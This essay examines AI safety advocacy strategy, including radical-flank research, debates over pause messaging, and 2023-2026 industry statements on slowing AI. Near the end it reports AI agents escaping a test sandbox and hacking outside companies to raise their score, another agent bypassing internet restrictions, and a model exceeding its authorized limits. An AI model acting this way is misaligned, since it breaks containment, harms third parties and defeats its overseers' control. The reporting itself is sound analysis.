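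One forum writer thought MIRI's early message had contributed. The message was that a single careful project should be a year or more ahead of less cautious rivals, but it didn't include criteria for recognizing that project, so DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic could each conclude that they fit the description. The writer wished that safety advocates had started publicly grading the companies ten years earlier. Someone replied that MIRI's document on what an adequate project would need should have come out in 2017 instead of 2022. Clearer criteria might have embarrassed a company that failed them, but a founder with money and confidence could still have promised to meet them later.

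The founders may still have been right. Another forum commenter had expected AGI to come from finance or from companies like Facebook and Microsoft, and considered OpenAI and DeepMind a clear improvement. Careful founders made things better if somebody else would have built AGI at about the same time anyway, but they probably made things worse if they started a race that would otherwise have begun years later.

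Grace objects that a careful developer winning the race doesn't help unless there is a way to make the system safe. In one of her models, a developer whose competitor is racing still does best to go as slowly as possible and put its effort into safety, because its safety research also helps the competitor, who may win. Her models are crude, but they suggest that a careful founder could, instead of racing, produce safety research that everyone can use.

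Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, draws the harshest conclusion from this history, that campaigners who feared AI have only ever accelerated it and are on course to do so again. "Only" is too strong, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the warnings. A commenter on a forum post of the piece agreed that safety leaders had made poor decisions, such as the failed attempt to remove Altman in 2023, but still saw merit in slowing down. If AI is dangerous, smaller disasters will probably come before any fatal one, and slower development leaves more time to learn from them.

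Landau-Taylor's history does show a weakness in counting supporters. The invented example treats all 70 persuaded people alike, but if one of them starts a frontier developer, the effect could outweigh the opinions of the other 69. An advocate who talks to wealthy or unusually capable people should therefore worry less about the average listener and more about what the boldest one might do. The slowdown message doesn't remove this danger, because people who hear it also learn how powerful AI could become. But it at least raises the possibility of stopping, so a listener who decides to build has to reject that option knowingly, as Altman did.

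Governments can reach the same conclusion as founders. According to one forum essay, American officials who know little about AGI may still slow AI down through rules prompted by ordinary worries about jobs or children. Officials who understand that AGI could give one country a decisive advantage are likely to race, a stage the essay calls the "valley of doom." They have a strong reason to hold back only if they also understand that nobody may be able to control AGI. The essay's example is Leopold Aschenbrenner, who acknowledged the existential risk in his account of the near future but still wanted the United States to accelerate to stay ahead.

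The valley is a conjecture, and nobody knows how wide it is. If it exists, persuading officials halfway could be worse than leaving them alone. Advocates who ask for more safety research would then need to be especially careful about emphasizing how capable AI will become, because their message gives no reason for restraint.

### Slowdown supporters who don't accept the problem

Some people support a slowdown without worrying about existential risk. They may fear for their jobs, resent companies that trained models on their work, or dislike what chatbots are doing to the news. An advocate can win their support by talking about these concerns, without mentioning extinction.

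Grace's post helped cause this problem. The forum LessWrong holds an annual review in which members reconsider older posts, and *The LessWrong 2022 Review* (RobertM, 2023) lists hers ninth by votes among 339 nominees. One reviewer called it among the most important posts of 2022 and guessed that it had been very influential, because slowing AI became a much more common goal around when it appeared. The reviewer thought most of its arguments were good, but had been hesitant about the strategy when reading an early draft and thought later events had partly justified this hesitation.

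The reviewer wanted a very strong reason before stopping any technology, because technological progress has driven much of humanity's success. The reviewer thought existential risk could be such a reason, but the arguments that were winning support concerned unemployment, copyright, disinformation and damage to traditional romance. In the reviewer's opinion, anyone who accepts these arguments ought to oppose a huge share of other technology as well. For example, the argument that machines should not take people's jobs applies equally well to the tractor.

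The reviewer admitted being tempted to ally with people who had these other concerns, since it would be an easy way to make progress and was probably the right decision. But it's hard to work with allies for long without starting to repeat their beliefs, and the reviewer feared it might already be too late for a sensible discussion of how much honest thinking to give up for a slowdown. Shah had worried that a slowdown might depend on the public's false beliefs, and this reviewer also worried about the campaigners' beliefs.

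The objection seems too sweeping in one respect, because people can object to the speed of a change without objecting to the change itself. Someone can want farm workers to have time to retrain without opposing tractors. Disinformation might also be a bigger problem with AI than with earlier technologies. An advocate who has looked into these arguments and believes them can use them honestly, though the reviewer's criticism does apply to advocates who use them because they persuade people.

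Even honest alliances may produce the wrong kind of slowdown. In the discussion of Grace's essay, one commenter expected a movement for privacy or against discrimination to ask for privacy rules rather than a limit on training a model with $10 billion worth of chips. If the movement did ask for that limit, the commenter argued, lawmakers would wonder what it had to do with privacy. Another participant answered that campaigners who took data ownership seriously would want to ban training on material people had created, which would seriously hinder the largest models. The first commenter replied that companies could train on data generated by AI, or on data that users had handed over by accepting a website's terms.

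A participant who had done some privacy campaigning in the 1990s, and had followed the field since, said the movement had not stopped companies and governments from collecting everyone's data. But it had won limits on what they may do with the data, and its demands for fairness had influenced AI research. If AI follows the same course, an alliance of this kind will get rules about how companies use their models more easily than limits on which models they train, and rules about use would do little about a model that is dangerous before anyone releases it.

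A more recent proposal is to campaign on a grievance whose remedy would slow the largest developers. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, a forum writer noticed that many people online dismissed his warning as a scheme to promote AI companies' shares or win them favorable regulations. The writer suggested campaigning for a law that would make companies sell any model trained on unlicensed copyrighted material at little more than the cost of running it. The writer argued that nobody could mistake this for a favor to the industry, that artists and authors with large followings would support it, and that investors would have less reason to fund the next training run. The writer hoped the resulting coalition could later press for an international treaty.

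The proposal has the advantage that its author sincerely believes the companies took the material unfairly. But the law would slow a company down only until it could afford the licenses, and the richest developers could afford them first. The artists would then have what they wanted, and an advocate seeking their support for a treaty would still have to persuade them that AI might kill everyone, so this route only postpones that argument.

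## Whether blunt advocates help or harm moderate ones

An advocate who can't choose between the two messages could leave one to someone else. MIRI can ask for a worldwide halt while other organizations ask for research grants. Grace pointed out that people outside the safety community can ask for a slowdown even if safety researchers feel they can't. But a senator who has met with MIRI will probably still remember that meeting when a more moderate group visits.

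Suppose one group asks a senator on Monday for a worldwide halt to AI development, and a moderate group asks on Tuesday that companies be required to report dangerous incidents. The first request could help the moderate group by making the second sound modest and sensible, which psychologists call a contrast effect. But the senator might also decide that everyone who worries about AI wants to shut it down, and see the moderate group as a more polite version of the first. Researchers who study social movements call the benefit a positive radical flank effect and the damage a negative one.

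Haines argues in *Radical Flank Effects* that whether a group counts as radical depends on how far outsiders see its aims, rhetoric and tactics as legitimate. PauseAI may therefore look radical to a machine-learning researcher but fairly ordinary to a voter, since polls show broad public support for a pause. It could make moderates look reasonable to researchers without changing anyone else's view of the moderates.

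### Radical tactics and radical goals

Haines studied how the funding of civil rights groups changed between 1957 and 1970, as parts of the movement became more radical. Such historical evidence tends to support the view that radicals help moderates, but it can't easily separate cause from effect. Radicals may turn to extreme tactics because moderates are getting all the attention, which can make it look as if the radicals caused the moderates' success.

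*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments, one about animal rights (1,116 participants) and one about climate change (1,656). Each participant read about an activist group, whose goals and tactics the experimenters varied separately, and then about a moderate group, whose description was the same for everyone.

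In the climate experiment, the first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all use of fossil fuels within a year. Its members either held marches and teach-ins or damaged company property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. Participants then rated their support for the moderate group.

| What the other group was like | Support for the moderate animal rights group (1 to 7) | Support for the moderate climate group (100-point scale) |
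|---|---|---|
| Moderate goal, peaceful tactics | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Moderate goal, radical tactics | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Radical goal, peaceful tactics | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Radical goal, radical tactics | 5.17 | 72.8 |

Radical tactics raised support for the moderate group from 5.01 to 5.25 in the animal rights experiment and from 69.3 to 73.2 in the climate one, averaged over both goals. Participants saw the moderate group as less radical by comparison and identified with it more. The effect on support was small, about a seventh of a standard deviation in each experiment, and it didn't depend on whether participants were Democrats or Republicans.

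Radical goals had no clear effect on support for the moderates. MIRI and PauseAI combine a far-reaching goal with peaceful tactics, so the third row of the table is closest to their situation. Support in that row is slightly higher than in the first, but chance could easily explain the difference. The climate result is also evidence against serious harm. If the four groups of participants were about the same size, a peaceful group with a radical goal probably reduced support for the moderates by no more than about two points.

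In the animal rights experiment, the radical goal of ending all human consumption of animals lowered a group's own support from 4.46 to 2.53, about twice the drop that radical tactics caused. An organization that makes extreme demands politely may therefore lose support without gaining any for its more moderate allies.

### Other tests of the effect

Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their method favored a contrast effect, because participants read about the two groups one right after the other. In real life, people may hear about a moderate group weeks after hearing about a radical one, and by then they may remember only that some activists behaved badly.

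Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of a real protest in *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*. In November 2022, Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, spent a week disrupting the M25, the motorway around London. The researchers surveyed 1,415 people before and after. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth and support it more.

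*Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate groups*, a report on the same surveys, equates the rise with 1.75 million people, which is 2.6 percent of the entire British population, including children. The researchers had no comparison group of people who had not heard the news. The annual UN climate summit took place the same month and may also have improved people's opinion of environmental groups.

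*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports a much larger experiment, which tested how 8,001 French citizens responded to four protests: a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transportation, and damage to infrastructure. The extreme protests didn't increase support for a more moderate climate group, although the experiment should have been large enough to detect an effect the size of the one Simpson and colleagues reported.

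Smaller studies have also produced conflicting results. In *The Radical Flank* (2024), Dasch, Bellm and colleagues had participants read about two groups protesting against a university's decision to serve less environmentally friendly food. Support for the peaceful group rose from 3.36 to 4.12 on a seven-point scale when the other group was violent. In *Replication of The Radical Flank*, Kane (2025) repeated the comparison with 127 Americans and found practically no difference. This casts doubt on an effect as large as the original half a standard deviation, but Kane would have needed around 1,600 participants to reliably detect the much smaller effect in the table.

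The results may vary partly because moderates can respond to radicals in different ways. In *They're going too far*, an experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults, a moderate climate group either endorsed another group or distanced itself from it. The moderates benefited when the other group was radical, but only if they distanced themselves from it. Support for the moderates was then 4.60 out of 7, compared with 3.72 if the other group was peaceful. When they endorsed the other group, support was 3.96 if it was radical and 3.84 if it was peaceful. The moderates in the table never mentioned the radicals and still gained a little, so disavowal can't be the whole explanation.

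### Damage to the cause

A gain for moderate groups is worth little if the cause itself becomes less popular. Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, in *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), studied protests that people see as harmful or highly disruptive. Such protests attract publicity, but across six experiments on movements including animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump, they made people identify less with the cause, as Stanford Graduate School of Business summarizes the results. Activists therefore have to choose between being noticed and being liked. (Two of the three researchers also worked on the experiments in the table. Their findings are compatible, since a protest can discredit the people who hold it while making their neighbors look good.)

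In the French experiment, extreme protests also lowered support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, and the more extreme the protest, the larger the drop. Other researchers have found a backlash only against the protesters. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies, with 178 Australian students and 511 people in the United Kingdom, in which extreme tactics turned people against the activists but not against the wider movement or climate action. Joly, Wagner and Carstens (2025), in *Worth the Risk?*, likewise found that people disliked protesters' obstruction but did not become less supportive of their demands.

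An average can also hide opposite reactions. After the M25 protests, people who already identified with a moderate climate group tended to support climate policies more as they became aware of Just Stop Oil, while those who had identified little with the group tended to support them less. This may not hurt a movement much if its opponents have already made up their minds. Advocates of slower AI development have more to lose, because majorities of both Republicans and Democrats think AI is moving too fast, and a protest that divided them could make that worry partisan.

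### A blunt argument made politely

Most of these studies concern blocked roads, damaged property or violence. Soares did none of these when he told a Harvard audience that superintelligence would kill everyone, and publishing a draft treaty doesn't involve them either. Simpson and colleagues suspect that activists' tactics influence the public more than their goals do, because people trust what activists have done more than what they say they want. If so, talks and books should have a weaker radical flank effect than blockades, whether that effect helps or harms moderates.

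Words can count as extreme behavior, though. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* lists inflammatory rhetoric along with blocking traffic and damaging property. Shouting that AI researchers are mass murderers probably qualifies, while calmly telling them that their work might kill everyone probably doesn't, although some researchers may not see a difference.

The studies also measured the reactions of bystanders rather than the people being criticized. For example, they didn't test whether Just Stop Oil made petroleum engineers more willing to hire a climate scientist from Friends of the Earth. Moderate AI safety advocates often depend on the people blunt advocates criticize, so Byrnes's fear of alienating researchers could be correct even if the public reacts as Simpson and colleagues found. The large surveys of AI researchers show no big backlash after the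 2023 pause letter, but they didn't measure how researchers felt about moderate safety groups.

### Telling the groups apart

Dividing the messages between groups works best when the audience can tell the groups apart. Simpson and colleagues warn that the benefit could shrink or reverse if opponents convince the public that moderates and radicals are the same people.

Well-funded critics of AI safety could easily present a cautious research group to voters as a branch of the movement that wants to ban AI. Many prominent people in the field share donors and speak at the same conferences. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes the field's close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with the help of quantitative reasoning. The investor Marc Andreessen has called efforts to communicate AI risks "propaganda" paid for with "unaccountable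 dark money", and a network of political groups backed by investors and AI executives has reported raising more than $75 million.

Moderates can disown conduct they dislike. The Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, a former television producer, to direct its public engagement. It parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to go to the laboratories and burn them down. The center said such statements did not reflect its values. Sherman said he regretted the wording and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut down the companies' work.

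A goal is harder to disown than a tactic. A researcher who thinks arson is wrong can easily say so, but one who privately agrees with MIRI that companies should stop can't honestly tell a senator that MIRI is going too far, even if the Austrian results suggest doing so would make the researcher more popular.

Simpson and colleagues suggest that moderates might benefit from "strategically deploying" radicals who differ from them mainly in tactics. This seems risky for AI safety groups, which already have a reputation for arranging things in private. If a moderate group secretly helped to plan a disruptive protest and then condemned it, anyone who found out would be right to treat the two groups as one. Groups that openly disagree don't have this problem, and they don't need to coordinate. MIRI can make its case and a research institute can make a different one, with each saying what it believes.

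### Ngo's warning

Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, worried more about what campaigning would do to the safety community than about public opinion. In a 2023 forum debate about pausing AI, he described two ways the community might develop, and admitted that he was exaggerating both.

In the future he preferred, the brightest young machine-learning researchers go to the AI safety community to talk about how the newest models work. They experiment constantly, build demonstrations over a weekend and get good at alignment research along the way. When the public eventually demands regulation, there are plenty of competent people to write the rules and staff the agencies.

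Ngo feared that AI safety would come to resemble the environmental movement, reaching more people but driving away many of the experts it needs. A friend of his was told in a safety setting that machine-learning researchers were "worse than Hitler", and he knew of people who hesitated to pay for ChatGPT because it felt like contributing to the problem. He wrote that environmentalists often block nuclear power and other valuable ways of dealing with climate change. He feared that safety advocates could similarly obstruct research on how models work inside, or on how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves, because that research might also help companies build or sell better products. The resulting laws would have many gaps, because the movement would care more about making a statement than about details.

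Ngo said that he worked at OpenAI and that these views were his own. He wanted slower AI development and thought public advocacy for strong rules could be valuable. He asked people campaigning for a pause to consider how their campaigning affected the community's culture, but he did not tell them to stop.

Someone in the thread replied that the story is just as plausible with the outcomes switched. Safety researchers who spend all their time with the latest models might make steady progress that comes too late, or draw more talent into capabilities research. A movement like environmentalism might build coalitions among very different interest groups, get national laws and international agreements onto the agenda, and move hundreds of billions of dollars into the equivalent of clean technology.

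Ngo agreed that climate activists had done well at getting money into renewable energy. But he thought alignment research would be much harder to speed up this way, because progress is difficult to measure, money is less of a limit, and the systems researchers need to understand keep changing. This is a fair reply about research funding, but it doesn't address the laws and agreements that an advocate of slower development mainly wants from a coalition.

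A former organizer of climate protests by school students also objected to the comparison. In that movement, activists told everyone to listen to the scientists, and the two groups supported each other, though the activists' opposition to nuclear power embarrassed the organizer. Ngo answered that a capabilities researcher who visits a safety group is more like an oil executive who wants to learn how to cut emissions than like a climate scientist, and he expected climate activists to receive that executive coldly.

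Ngo's best evidence was an exchange in which somebody had dismissed research into the inner workings of models as likely to help companies "safety-wash" their products. He asked the people who disagreed with him whether such views wouldn't spread as the community became more activist. One of them thought people didn't have to choose between two cultures, since they could agree with activists about whatever the activists got right. That is good advice for an individual, but Ngo was arguing that a movement's culture influences which claims its members bother to check.

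Ngo has also made the opposite criticism. According to Transformer, he told a survey of 17 AI safety experts around 2024 that the field relied too much on fundraising and private deals and neglected its public image. He argued that outsiders struggle to trust people's stated motives when those motives keep leading to the same results as a deliberate pursuit of power would.

### The attack on Altman's home

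Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. His backpack reportedly contained a manifesto with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. Transformer reported that he had written online about existential risk from AI, and had reportedly posted 34 messages over a couple of years in PauseAI's public chat forum.

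PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Other people who worry about AI also quickly condemned it. Many users on Reddit and Instagram were delighted, and some asked where they could contribute to the suspect's bail.

Transformer argued that the attack may have been a foreseeable result of warning people about extinction before building a broad coalition that could turn their fear and anger into political action. It compared the amount of anger online with the turnout at Stop the AI Race, a protest in San Francisco about three weeks earlier where both Soares and PauseAI's Holly Elmore spoke. Between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people came to support demands such as asking chief executives to pause if everyone else did too. Transformer argued that if ordinary people had a movement that addressed their own worries,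 fewer of them would cheer for arson or attempt it.

One attacker's case can't show how a message generally affects its audience. Millions of people have heard that AI might cause human extinction, and a person who turns to violence may have many other reasons. Transformer itself points out that climate campaigners have talked about existential stakes for decades without as much violence as one would expect if such talk reliably radicalized people.

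The case also gives some reason to doubt the proposed remedy. If the reports about the chat forum are accurate, the suspect had already found a group that organizes legal protests and rejects violence, and this outlet wasn't enough. A larger movement might still have reached other angry people, but it would also have had more members on its fringes whom nobody was watching.

The experiments in which radical tactics helped moderates offer little reassurance, because participants read only a few sentences about invented groups, and no newspaper or politician was telling them that the moderates shared the blame. Climate Matters' *Study of the month*, on a 2025 review of research into protest, links harmful effects particularly to violence, and violence against people would be wrong even if it helped moderates.

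The attack added urgency to an older disagreement about whether AI safety should become a popular movement. Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, told Transformer that Congress is certain to pass laws on AI and that organized groups of voters will decide what those laws contain. He would organize voters around jobs, surveillance, children and data centers. He thinks the problems in these areas come from the same unaccountable power that makes superintelligence dangerous.

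Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, thinks the safety community's main assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular movement could ruin both. He also fears that a movement that took up every concern about AI would end up dropping existential risk. Transformer replies that existential risk ranks so low among the public's concerns about AI that it may need a coalition to get lawmakers' attention at all. But that low ranking would also make existential risk the easiest demand for the coalition to drop when lawmakers offered a compromise.

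## Whether events or messages made a slowdown acceptable, 2023 to 2026

When the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies for a six-month pause in March 2023, none did. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier", meaning to control how fast the most capable AI improves. Advocates who favor asking early can say that three years of blunt requests made this agreement possible. Those who prefer to wait for evidence can say that the 2023 request came too soon, and that company leaders changed their minds only when AI systems started doing alarming things.

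The change that needs explaining is in the positions of company leaders and their staff. In summer 2025, Verasight had already found that two-thirds of Americans favored a temporary pause, and as far as the surveys can show, AI researchers' views on the pace of development have changed little since 2023.

### Three statements and who signed them

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable and include every important developer, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the companies couldn't arrange one quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules for outside auditors to enforce.

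The letter also contained most of the research message. Its signatories wanted public money for technical safety research, and wanted developers to focus on making existing systems more accurate, transparent and trustworthy. Someone could agree with both requests and still refuse to sign because of the pause.

Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) explained that the pause would not affect products already on the market or most AI research. BCS, the British professional body for computing, was not satisfied and organized a more optimistic letter that July. Fortune (2023) quoted its view that a pause was unrealistic and "played into the hands of bad actors".

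The Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on extinction in May 2023. According to the center's *Statement on AI Risk*, it was meant to make severe risks easier to discuss and to show how many experts took them seriously. The statement named no policy. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, called for guardrails and new institutions in the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, but signatories did not have to endorse these.

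Its signatories included Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. None of them had signed the pause letter two months earlier. AI had not changed much in those two months, so for company heads in 2023 the content of the request seems to have mattered more than the state of the evidence. But the organizers were also different, and some executives may not have wanted to join Elon Musk, who had signed the first letter. The executives' support also drew suspicion, and the Los Angeles Times (2023) asked in a headline whether the warning was a marketing ploy.

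In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organized the pause letter, went much further and called for a prohibition on superintelligence. The short introduction to its *Statement on Superintelligence* mentions human extinction, but it puts economic obsolescence and the loss of freedom and dignity first, so people with quite different worries could sign. A later newsletter from the institute lists Steve Bannon and Susan Rice among the signatories, as well as researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

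Signature counts are a poor way to compare these statements. The superintelligence statement's site has shown 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from another group's petition, while the institute's list of open letters has given 134,015 for it. The Center for AI Safety, by contrast, confirmed its signatories by email or personal contact. It is more useful to look at whether the heads of the leading companies would sign each request, including the one employees made in 2026.

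| Date | Request | Heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Pause the largest training runs for at least six months | None signed |
| May 2023 | Treat the risk of extinction as a global priority | All three signed |
| October 2025 | Prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus and public support | None signed |
| July 2026 | Develop the tools to control the pace of automated AI development | Amodei signed; OpenAI endorsed it as a company |

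AI became far more capable between 2023 and 2025, but this didn't bring the three men any closer to signing a demand to stop. They signed or supported requests that didn't require them to change their current work.

### The months before the attack

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic revealed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos had learned to find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), this pushed the Trump administration into acting as a gatekeeper for the industry. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended two later models for several weeks to comply with export controls and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The government was therefore already holding back products, though it was not limiting what companies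 could train.

On 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. It disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's code, and warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. Within a week or so Amodei had also published an essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, in which he compares governments to Treebeard, the ancient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

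These statements matter for working out what persuaded whom, because they came more than a month before the incident that usually gets the credit.

### The attack and the employees' letter

In July, agents built on OpenAI's models escaped from a locked environment where the company was testing their hacking skills. They reached the open internet and broke into at least two outside companies, Modal Labs and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for developers. Nobody had told them to do this, and Axios describes the attack as the agents' own attempt to get a higher score on the test. OpenAI disclosed it on 21 July.

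Altman said the security breach was the first he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause training. He said on a podcast that the world might have to pace AI development to give society time to strengthen its defenses.

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and more than 1,200 by the next day. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

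The letter argued that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the results. It said that society may need the option of slowing AI development, but that no company or country wants to slow down alone and the world lacks the tools to slow everyone together. The signatories therefore asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

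The request concerned preparation and did not ask anyone to slow down, so people could sign it while thinking the present pace was fine, and some did. One Anthropic employee wrote that he didn't believe the pace was dangerous yet. A Google researcher warned that a badly designed attempt at pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he thought a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one. Another signatory, at OpenAI, said that the world might soon urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban on AI development.

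In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi praised the letter's use of "pace" instead of "pause" as one of the moves that made so many signatures possible, and thought the word "stop" would have lost a lot of them. Nate Soares of MIRI called "pace" a weasel word. He was glad the letter existed but compared its signatories to engineers who knew that a bridge might collapse and began by saying that it could greatly improve people's commutes. He wanted the letter to say that society may need the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control. thezvi agreed that this sentence would have been better but still supported leaving it out.

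OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its language. OpenAI's endorsement said that "at some point in the future" AI might be advancing so fast that the world would need to pace it. Before the 2023 pause letter, the company had similarly written that "at some point" the most advanced projects might need independent review and an agreement to limit the growth of computing power. The signatories of the pause letter quoted this passage and answered, "That point is now." Three years later, OpenAI still officially placed that point in the future, a week after disclosing that its agents had hacked two companies.

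### Amodei's essay and the replies

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". This is a much stronger claim than the one in the employees' letter. He gave two reasons: AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, partly because it was helping to build its own successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what poorly controlled agents could do.

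His plan has three steps. First, independent evaluators would get the same access to a company's systems as its employees. Anthropic committed to this step alone and promised to take it immediately, though it doesn't directly slow development. Second, frontier developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits, with government help where necessary. Third, countries would coordinate internationally, including with authoritarian governments.

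Altman replied the same day that he agreed about pacing and that OpenAI would admit independent evaluators too. The next day he added that companies could start reassuring the public without waiting for legislation or an antitrust exemption. Hassabis also agreed, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Musk wrote "Dario is right", but then said that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. By that interpretation, a company can support pacing the frontier while training as fast as ever.

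Mark Zuckerberg was less enthusiastic, implying that the industry didn't need to slow down together and pointing out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

President Trump rejected the idea outright. *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) reports that he said it would hand China an advantage, later called its premise a "sick conspiracy", and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto) reports that China's state-run Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Trump's refusal mattered most because the employees had asked for an international effort led by Washington.

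At the end of September, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The outside auditor resembles Amodei's first step, but those terms don't commit a company to any pace of development.

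### What the companies actually slowed

Musk signed the 2023 call for a pause, and by that July he was running a new AI company, xAI. His record is a good reason not to assume that people who endorse a slowdown will act on it. The people who made the 2026 endorsements had more to lose by keeping their word, which is another reason to separate what they said from what their companies did.

OpenAI paused training on its most capable model, GPT-6 Astra, for a little over two weeks in the summer before releasing it to a limited group. In late September an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions, and OpenAI paused other training and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed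 within its authorized limits in tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In November, Anthropic paused a release and delayed training by six weeks.

These delays were real, and companies made them alone despite having signed or endorsed a letter about how hard it is to slow down alone. Competition evidently allows a delay of a few weeks. But nothing in 2026 came close to what the signatories of the 2023 letter wanted, which was for every leading developer to stop at the same time for at least six months, in a way that outsiders could check.

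OpenAI's pauses also look more like a response to a fault than to campaigners. The company had lost control of its own agents and needed to fix them, which doesn't imply that it accepted the case for slower AI development.

In November Amodei turned to legislation in his second essay on pacing. He argued that the size of the risk depends on how companies build AI and how societies govern it, and he proposed principles for a law. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says that Amodei offered five elements as a minimum and opposed broad federal preemption, which would override state AI laws. thezvi complained that Anthropic, by still racing toward superintelligence while trying to set a good example, gave its competitors a reason to do both.

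### Did blunt advocates prepare the ground?

If earlier demands for a slowdown made the 2026 statements possible, those statements should contain ideas from the demands, and people inside the companies should have started to accept a slowdown before the July attack.

There is some evidence of both. The employees' letter rests on a point that the 2023 signatories also made, that restraint has to cover all the important developers and that governments may have to arrange it. Some company researchers had already signed the 2025 call for a prohibition. Max Tegmark had hoped that the pause letter would make it safe to speak up, and by 2026 hundreds of company employees were doing so under their own names. (Nearly a quarter of the first 1,134 signatories were still anonymous, even though two of their employers endorsed the letter.)

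But the people who changed their minds generally gave the blunt advocates no credit. In January 2026 Amodei complained about people who had "called for extreme actions without having the evidence that would justify them" (quoted in thezvi's *On The Adolescence of Technology*). In September he said that the models of 2023 couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. An OpenAI employee called *Pacing the Frontier* the first letter of its kind that he found meaningfully reasonable, so the earlier ones apparently hadn't persuaded him.

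This doesn't settle the matter, because radicals can help moderates who disown them, as in the Austrian experiment, and Amodei may have benefited from people who wanted far more than he did. But the explanation then fits whether company leaders praise the campaigners, ignore them or insult them, which weakens it. It would be more convincing if the campaigners had seen the change coming. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had warned about superintelligence for years, became noticeably more optimistic about the world's choices when the letter appeared, and thezvi wrote that support was stronger than people like him had thought.

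### People already inside the companies

The research message may have worked more slowly, by persuading worried people to take jobs at AI companies and persuading the companies to hire them. If so, the companies with the most such people should have been the first to change their position on a slowdown, and the signatories should include many people who had cared about safety for years.

Anthropic moved first, seven weeks before the employees' letter. Its staff were also the most likely to sign it, according to a count that thezvi reproduces. The staff numbers come from LinkedIn and are rough.

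| Company | Signatories | Staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Musk's company was conspicuously missing. This is roughly what one would expect from Alexander's argument about shaming the careful companies, since the company with the strongest reputation for caution responded most. But Anthropic's leaders had signed the letter themselves, which may have made it easier for their staff to sign.

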